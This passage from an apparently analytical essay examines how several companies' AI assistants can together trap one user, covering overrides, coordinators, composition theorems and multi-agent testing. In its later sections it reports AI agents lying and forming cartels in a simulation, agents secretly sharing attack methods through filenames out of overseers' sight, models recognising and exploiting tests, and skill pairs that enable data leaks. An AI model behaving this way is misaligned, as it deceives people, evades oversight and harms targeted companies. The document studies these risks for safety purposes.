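In the software queue, the guidance gave all the agents an order of priority, and the lead began by announcing which item to drop. Averaged over the queue scenarios, Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead as with one. Clear instructions also made the separate agents at the clinic more successful than the coordinator, at 95 percent against 84 percent over all the clinic scenarios. Some of the apparent benefit of central authority may therefore come from knowing the priorities.

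### How far this carries over to unrelated companies

The percentages from these experiments don't transfer to a case like Doreen's. In the sepsis task, one designer wrote every agent's instructions, and the lead could open every file, but a bank is unlikely to let a phone maker's agent edit its fraud rules. The scenarios in *Worse Together* also differ from her case because they involve several users competing for one resource, while she was one user facing several assistants.

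Diffusion of responsibility applies only partly to Doreen's case. An agent in a team may notice a failure and leave it to a colleague, but her watch couldn't see her payment, so reminding it of its responsibility would have changed nothing. The unread messages are a closer match, because they show that a question can be sent without reaching whoever has to act on it. The same remedy might work for her bank, which could have a rule that a customer fails a check only if the customer's phone confirms that it rang.

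That rule needs cooperation between two companies but no coordinator. A coordinator would need much more. Paliskara and colleagues warn against assuming that a shared setting will have a lead, so someone would have to create the role, perhaps through a law or the phone's operating system. Feng and colleagues advise regulators to begin with the features that companies have the least reason to build voluntarily, and an override that works on another company's product is surely one of them.

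### The user or the coordinator

The strongest reason to give the user authority is that she knows things no assistant knows. Doreen knew about the flat, the deadline and her sister's new account. If she was wrong, she would also bear the loss, and her mistake would affect only her own affairs.

Assistants have the least reason to defer to a user's authority when she is deceived or seriously ill. Pressure from someone close to her is harder to detect than deception or illness. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that assistants designed for one person may mistake another person's speech for their user's. A controlling partner might therefore be able to cancel a protection by speaking in the same room. He might also stand over her while she cancels it herself, and every identity check would then succeed.

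A coordinator could detect that the bank's hold and the phone's filter were working against each other. But to judge how much they harmed Doreen, it would need information about her plans, her money and perhaps her health. Whoever controlled the coordinator would control a great deal of her life. If her son had set it up, as he did her call filter, he could have learned far more about her than he did from two alerts.

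A coordinator's mistakes also spread. If it wrongly concluded that Doreen was confused, all five assistants might act on that conclusion together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) illustrates this on a small scale with nine agents that had to divide their requests between two services with limited capacity. They wasted less capacity when each had a different number to work from than when all nine had the same one. In two of the models, the agents chose each service about equally often either way. The waste differed because agents with the same number tended to choose the same service at the same time.

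In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that groups of well-behaved agents still need institutions to govern them, but acknowledge that people have built some such institutions as "coercive regimes". This is a good reason to keep a coordinator's powers narrow. The coordinator could tell Doreen which restrictions were in conflict and ask the bank to use a different check, but it could not impose restrictions of its own. It also should not be able to cancel the bank's check, because a scammer who deceived the coordinator would then get past every safeguard at once.

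The final decision should probably stay with an adult user unless there is independent evidence of a scam or a loss of capacity. In that case, neither the user nor a commercial coordinator seems a suitable final judge, and an outside body would be a better choice.

### Overrides that expire, wait or leave a record

An override can be temporary. Herrmann uses *intervenability* for a design that lets people change an automated system's behaviour for a limited time. The change ends by itself, the system keeps running in the background, and the user can undo the change. Herrmann contrasts this with an off switch. Some truck drivers turn off their emergency-braking assistant near motorway junctions because it brakes when cars merge ahead of them, and then forget to turn it back on. A button that paused the assistant for a set time would avoid this.

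A pause of that kind would have suited Doreen's call filter. The bank told her at 9:10 that someone would ring. If her phone had offered to let unknown callers through for an hour, the 9:40 call would have reached her, and the filter would have been working again by 10:10. A fixed period can also be too short. If the bank had first rung at 10:25, the filter would have blocked the call.

A delayed override takes effect only after a wait, which gives a scam victim time to think or to talk to someone. The right length of the wait depends on who uses the override. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 customers override a payment hold, and 50 of them are scam victims. If a four-hour wait makes 2 percent of the 950 genuine customers miss a deadline and gives 40 percent of the victims enough time to realize they are being scammed, it harms 19 people and saves 20. If a 24-hour wait raises those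 shares to 10 percent and 60 percent, it harms 95 people and saves 30. Doreen could have accepted a four-hour wait, since her money would have gone out soon after one o'clock.

The delay can also come before the protective action. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This wouldn't work for a payment hold, because the money could be gone before the countdown finished, but it would work for a mild health alert. Doreen's watch could have given her ten minutes to reply that she was annoyed with her bank before it contacted her son. Ten minutes would be far too long for a suspected heart attack.

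A logged override takes effect immediately but leaves a record. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for long-term personal assistants, would let users refuse, pause, revoke or reverse an agent's actions, and would keep audit logs when the stakes are high. Although a log can't recover stolen money, it can show that a customer overrides the same false alarm every week, which Herrmann would treat as a reason to reconfigure the system. It can also prevent confusion between organisations. In one of Herrmann's examples, a security company needs to be able to confirm that a homeowner cancelled a burglar alarm. But a controlling partner who can read the log would see every attempt to get around him.

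Little of this has been tried. Herrmann found isolated examples, such as a heating system with a "party" button, but no complete interface of this kind. Experiments are difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that are hard to reproduce.

### Instructions given in advance

A user can also decide, while she is calm and well, how assistants should treat her later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the story to argue that a system should not honour every later request to change its rules. If something will predictably take over a person's judgment, refusing her request at that moment protects her agency.

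This fits a romance scam well, but it depends on recognising one. If Doreen had told her bank last year to hold any large payment to a new account for a day, however much she objected, the instruction would have been sensible, but her sister would have lost the flat. She could reduce this risk by allowing an exception, such as when a friend confirms that a payment is genuine. Choosing that friend in private would also give her some protection against a controlling relative.

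*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) describes software that could carry out such instructions. The user selects sets of rules and decides how strictly each should apply. A supervising agent checks every action against these rules before it takes effect, and can ask the user when the rules conflict or the case is unclear. A fixed minimum of safety rules applies whatever the user chooses.

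Yan's results suggest that many people would leave the important choices open. Only 26 of the 140 rules in that study settled anything in advance. For private information, "never" would have blocked every excess action and no necessary one, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They couldn't know beforehand that it would work so well, and "never" rules for other kinds of action blocked 11 necessary steps. Yan proposes that software learn from repeated answers and suggest narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to one particular person.

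Even a well-chosen rule has to work across company boundaries. Doreen might have told her phone to let her bank's calls through at any time. The phone could follow that rule only if it recognised the caller as the bank, but the bank's automatic dialler gave no name.

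## Testing combinations of assistants before deployment

A lab that tested Doreen's bank and phone assistants together would have found that the bank's calls never rang. It might still have approved the pair, because she could drive to the branch. Only a test that included the car's assistant would have shown that she could lose that option too.

Some faults appear only when three or more assistants act together, so testing pairs can miss them. Suppose a man needs heart tablets by evening. He can phone his pharmacy, which delivers free, drive there himself, or pay a courier to fetch them. His phone's scam protection can block the call, his car's fatigue detection can keep it from starting, and his bank can hold the payment. Any one of these restrictions leaves him two options, any two leave him one, and all three leave him none. A lab that tests each assistant alone and then every pair will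 run six tests, and all six will pass.

### Spera's theorem

Cosimo Spera, of the company Minerva CQ, gives a general account of such failures in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. It rests on four definitions:

- A *capability* is something a system can do, such as reading a file.
- A *rule* says that a system with every capability in one set also gains the capabilities in another.
- The *closure* of a starting set is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears.
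- A set is *safe* if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can become unsafe when combined. In the proof, a system that has both capabilities u₁ and u₂ gains a third, f, which is forbidden. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe, because gaining f requires both capabilities and so each set is its own closure. But the closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe. For example, if one agent can read private files but not send anything, and another can send messages but not read the files, together they can leak the files.

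The failure requires a rule with more than one condition. If every rule had a single condition, two agents together could reach only what at least one of them could reach alone. Spera calls these simpler models "pairwise", which is confusing because testing agents in pairs would catch the failure in the proof's own example.

The example of the man's tablets requires a further result about *minimal unsafe sets*, which are unsafe sets of capabilities that become safe if any one capability is removed. Spera shows that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. If it takes three agents to supply such a set, testing them in pairs will not find it.

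We can apply this to a user by replacing capabilities with restrictions. The starting elements are the blocked call, the disabled car and the held payment. The forbidden result is that the user has no way to get the tablets, and a single rule produces it when all three restrictions are present. Any two of them are then safe together, but all three form a minimal unsafe set.

This adapts the theorem, which is about what agents can jointly do, to what a person loses. The fit is imperfect because an agent in Spera's model never loses a capability, whereas restrictions end. So the man is stuck only if all three restrictions overlap for long enough before evening.

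The theorem also doesn't show how often such failures happen. Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent included a step that required several conditions to hold at once. Such steps are common in agents' work, but the figure doesn't measure how often agents become unsafe, let alone how often users get stuck. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new, and has a provisional patent on the checking methods.

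### Too many combinations to try

Twenty systems make 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 1,048,576 subsets in all. Testing every subset for one minute each would take a lab about two years, assuming each system is either on or off. If each system had three settings, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations.

Spera's work suggests a shortcut, because every subset of a safe set is also safe. If the man could still get his tablets with all 20 systems restricting him at once, no smaller combination of those restrictions could trap him, and the lab could stop after one test. That test will usually fail, since hardly anyone could manage under 20 restrictions. The lab then has to find the smallest combinations that trap him, which it can do by identifying the systems that can close each of his three routes. If each route has two systems that can close it, each on its own, and no system affects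 more than one route, there are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of these combinations to examine.

The lab can quickly check one of these sets by confirming that it traps him and that ending any one restriction frees him. Spera classifies this check as computationally hard, but the paper's own method of computing closures does it in a few fast steps. Finding all the minimal sets can take much longer, because 20 systems can have as many as 184,756 of them. The lab also has to know every route, including those that no product's documentation will mention, such as the neighbour who is willing to collect the tablets.

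The shortcut works for restrictions but not always for assistants. A delivery app might add a restriction but also offer a fourth route, so removing the app could leave the man worse off.

### Smart-home apps that are safe alone

Testing of this kind is most developed for smart homes. Different developers write small apps that respond to sensors and control devices, and a household may install several over time in a combination no one has tested. In 2018, two teams searched for dangerous combinations of apps on Samsung's SmartThings platform.

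*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) turned each app's source code into a model of its devices' possible states and the events that change them. It then merged the models of apps that might run together. A program called a model checker searched the merged model for any state that broke a stated property, such as a rule that the heater and the air conditioner must never run at the same time. When a model checker finds a violation, it also shows the sequence of events that led to it.

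In one of their examples, a smoke alarm opens a valve to supply the fire sprinklers. A leak detector then senses the water and shuts the valve. Both apps are protective and work as designed. Another example involves three apps. The first turns on a light when it detects smoke, the second switches the house from "away" to "home" when the light comes on, and the third locks the front door whenever that setting changes. In a fire, the three together lock the door, though no two of them would do so in response to smoke.

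Celik and colleagues tested 65 apps against 35 properties. Nine apps broke at least one property on their own. They also examined 28 groups of apps. Three of these groups, with 17 apps in total, broke 11 properties in combination.

*IoTSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) used a similar method to check 150 apps in 76 configurations against 45 properties. It found 147 violations and attributed 135 to interactions between apps, although at least one of the listed examples involves a single app. The other 12 came from failed devices or lost messages. In one violation, four apps together unlocked the front door while people slept, because the lights going off at night changed the house's setting. The paper reports that all four apps were necessary, so testing every pair and every group of three would have missed the violation.

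Their study also shows how much depends on the user's settings. Seven student volunteers configured a thermostat app that could control either a heater or an air conditioner. Five connected it to both, so it would turn on both on a hot day. Doreen's call filter was also a setting someone had chosen, so a bank that tested its calls only on phones with factory settings might never have found the problem.

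Nguyen and colleagues analysed apps, none of which checked whether a device had carried out its command. Doreen's bank made a similar mistake when it treated a call that never rang as a failed security check.

The method slowed sharply as the event sequences grew longer. With five apps and ten devices, a laptop took about seven seconds to check sequences of six events and more than 23 hours to check sequences of eleven. Each extra event multiplied the time by four to eight. At that rate, a computer a thousand times as fast could check sequences only three to five events longer in the same time. Some later tools save time by checking less. *A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification* (2022) describes one, HomeGuard, that analyses automation rules pair by pair, and such a tool could miss the smoke-and-door example.

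Model checking also can't show whether a violation is harmful. Celik and colleagues asked SmartThings users about the apps that had failed when tested individually. One user said he relied on a seemingly faulty app, which sounds an alarm when a flood sensor finds no water, to remind him to water his Christmas trees.

### Testing language-model agents in combination

The smart-home apps followed fixed code that researchers could read. A language model may respond differently to the same situation, and nobody can read its decision rules from its code. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers adapt model checking to agents built on language models. Each state records facts such as which tools an agent has used or whether it has exposed personal data. Researchers treat the language model as a component that could produce any of several outputs, or estimate the probability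 of an unsafe state from records of past runs.

The connections between agents are also hard to test. Engineers normally test a machine's parts first, then test only what each stage of assembly adds. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that this requires knowing how the parts will interact. Agents work out much of their interaction while running, so there may be no specification of it to test.

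*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the smart-home studies. The researchers studied "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to an AI agent. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry, 651 passed inspection individually. The researchers then checked all 211,575 pairs of these 651 for ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data out.

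Wang and colleagues' scanner flagged 22.25 percent of the pairs. A person audited 200 of the flags with help from two language models. After weighting the results by how common each kind of flag was, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2 percent of the flags were valid. If the false flags are spread evenly, about 4 percent of all pairs would be dangerous, and scanning one skill at a time would miss all of them.

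Testing pairs is enough here because every dangerous set of capabilities contains a dangerous pair. Three of the ten forbidden combinations involve three capabilities, but each of those includes a forbidden combination of two. The man's three restrictions are dangerous together even though no two of them are, so testing pairs would miss the danger to him.

An agent with a dangerous combination of skills also won't necessarily use it. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, and varied which skills were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a dangerous pair and in 17 of 18 with no skills. The skills determined what an agent could do, but the model and the request had much more influence on whether it did it.

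A larger study in October, *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026), found 612 dangerous chains among 13,598 skills that had passed individual checks, and 79.2 percent were exploitable across nine combinations of agent and model. Both studies tested for damage that an agent could do with its combined powers, but not for new limits on what its user can do.

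### A test for combined restriction

No published test measures how separately made assistants restrict the same person. Several parts of such a test do exist, and the table lists them with a proposal for the rest.

| Part of the test | What exists | What is proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Language models that play residents of a smart home | Users with deadlines, some falsely flagged and some in real danger |
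| Triggers | Deliberate faults in groups of agents | One event that sets off several companies' assistants |
| Essential options | Checks of devices against stated properties | A count of the routes a user can still find and use |
| Lifting | Simulated homes in which time passes and hazards develop | Time until the user can do what she was trying to do |
| Override | Designs for recording and withdrawing permission | A check that a cancellation reaches every system and everyone alerted |

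Simulated users are the most developed part of this testing. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play someone at home. The model is given the time, the temperature and a list of devices, and decides how to set each device, while another program checks whether the house breaks any of ten rules. But the model's instructions also specify when to turn on the heater, so the simulated resident knows more than most real ones would. The models used in the study are several generations old. Current ones could play a much wider range of people, including someone who distrusts the phone number in a voicemail and calls the one on her card instead.

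Some simulated users should be in real danger, because if every alarm were false, assistants that never acted would score best. A lab should report both how many scams and crashes a set of assistants prevents and the options it takes away from users.

The lab should also run each simulated day with a shared trigger, such as a bad night's sleep that affects the watch, the car and the health monitor. Otherwise it could miss correlated errors, in which one cause misleads several assistants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar test for connected agents, in which testers delay responses, corrupt intermediate results or disable a service, then measure whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

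Waiting for rare combinations to arise in simulation would be too slow. Suppose all three of the man's routes close on one day in 10,000. A lab that simulated 1,000 days would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no closures like this, and it would need about 30,000 days for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. In a city of a million people like him, about 100 would lose all three routes every day. The lab can avoid the wait by forcing the trigger, but that shows only what happens once the trigger occurs, so the lab still needs real data on how often it does.

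The lab would count the routes that stay open all day for each essential option, such as paying, travelling, calling for help, getting medicine and declining help. A route should count only if the simulated user can find it from what the assistants tell her. By that standard, switching off the call filter would not have counted as a route for Doreen.

The lab can then separate the combined effect from the individual ones. Let L be the number of hours the man spends without any route to his tablets, and let 1, 2 and 3 stand for the three assistants. The lab runs the same day eight times, with every possible selection of them switched on, and calculates

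L(1,2,3) − L(1,2) − L(1,3) − L(2,3) + L(1) + L(2) + L(3) − L(none).

If his three routes are closed together for six hours, the first term is 6 and the others are all 0, so the three-way effect is six hours. If each assistant added one hour regardless of the others, the sum would be 3 − 6 + 3 − 0 = 0. The test includes a run with every assistant switched off because he may have bad days without them. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about single agents that offer help unasked. Staying silent is one of an agent's options, so a good test measures whether intervening was better.

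The lab should measure how long a restriction lasts, from when the user loses an option until she can use it again. A company might count only until it approves a release, even if the release takes effect the next morning. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home, has some of the features this test needs. Time advances with every action, hazards develop on their own, and the same smoke alarm can have four causes that call for different responses. The simulation includes sensors, household devices and a robot, but a test of combined restriction would also need a simulated bank, phone and car.

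Finally, the lab cancels a false alarm and checks every system that acted on it and every relative who received an alert. Tang and colleagues describe a permission record that changes only when the user verifiably gives or withdraws consent, not when she merely seems to accept something. Their design is for one agent. When the systems belong to different companies, the bank might release the man's payment while his phone and car continued to restrict him. He would get his tablets by courier, so the systems would pass the count of options but fail the test of the override.

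### What developers test now

Published tests of several agents together are scarce. In August 2026, Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviewed system cards, the documents that developers publish about the testing of a new model. It found some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The only other example was Vending Bench Arena, a business simulation in which Claude had lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. That simulation provides useful evidence about agents that compete, but little evidence about agents that each try to protect the same person.

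Developers also deploy groups much larger than those in their published tests. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, while its published data on cybersecurity tasks covers groups of at most 16. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI controlled all 10,000 agents, so it could at least assemble them for a test.

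*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that there are fewer established technical practices for testing and deploying agents than for other stages of their development. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI, and reports that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models more often recognise a test and exploit its loopholes. An assistant that recognised a simulated customer might impose fewer restrictions on her than on a real one.

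Testers also cannot assume that agents without an official communication channel will act independently. Anderson recounts how OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, used filenames in an internal software store as a hidden message board. Agents that were supposed to work separately then shared methods and cited one another's behaviour as a reason to continue an attack on a real company. Testing each agent alone could not have shown how the group's behaviour would develop.

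### Who could run the tests

The smart-home researchers had the apps' source code, but banks have good reason to keep their fraud rules secret, because scammers would study them. Carmakers and phone makers don't want to reveal designs to competitors. Each company could instead supply a sealed test version of its product that reports, for a given event, whether the product would restrict the user, for how long and what would end the restriction. A neutral lab could connect these versions without seeing inside them. The lab would have to compare the results with customers' experience, in case a company submitted a less restrictive version than the one it sells.

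Rivals do sometimes cooperate in this way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Those banks all lose money to fraud, but they lose little when a customer's tablets don't arrive, so they would have less reason to pay for a test of combined restriction unless a law required it.

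It isn't obvious who would enforce such a law. The same report distinguishes agents under one organisation, under rules agreed by several organisations, and in open environments with no central authority. Doreen's assistants are closest to the last group. A financial regulator can give orders to her bank but not to her carmaker. The company behind her phone's operating system could see more of her products than most companies could, but it also made the call filter and competes with some of the other makers.

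A consumer organisation could start without anyone's permission by buying the products and auditing them from outside, as one team did with four chatbots. It would need real bank accounts and real money, and some of its test payments might look enough like fraud to get the accounts closed.

Testers could save effort by choosing sets of products that people already own. If 1 percent of households had a combination that could trap someone, a random sample of 300 households would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Testers could then reproduce those 300 sets, with the households' own settings, instead of testing a million subsets, most of which no household owns.

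### What only monitoring can find

Some combinations become dangerous after passing every test. A software update can change when a car refuses to start, and a new phone feature can block calls that used to get through. People also adapt. Peter, the fictional teenager whose AI assistants discussed his mood, began leaving his phone in a locker, which a simulation written beforehand might not have included. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a wide gap between researchers' simplified tests of groups of agents and what happens after deployment, partly because agents adapt to one another.

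Monitoring has the same weakness as testing if each company watches only its own product. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant was weakening people's control over their lives. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, and all the conversations came from a single provider. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they could not tell whether a user's bank had also blocked her card that morning. Users gave higher than average ratings to conversations flagged as moderately or severely risky, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction could miss the problem.

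Public databases of AI incidents mostly record harms that have already been in the news, so they would probably not include a lost deposit on a flat.

Doreen's own phone could keep a better record, listing each restriction, when it began and ended, and which option it closed. She could choose to give the list to an investigator after a bad day. Suppose 200 people did this and 40 of them had both a payment hold and a call filter. Investigators would still need to know how many people with the same two restrictions had no trouble, which means collecting records from ordinary days too. They would also hear least from people who could not get a call or message through.
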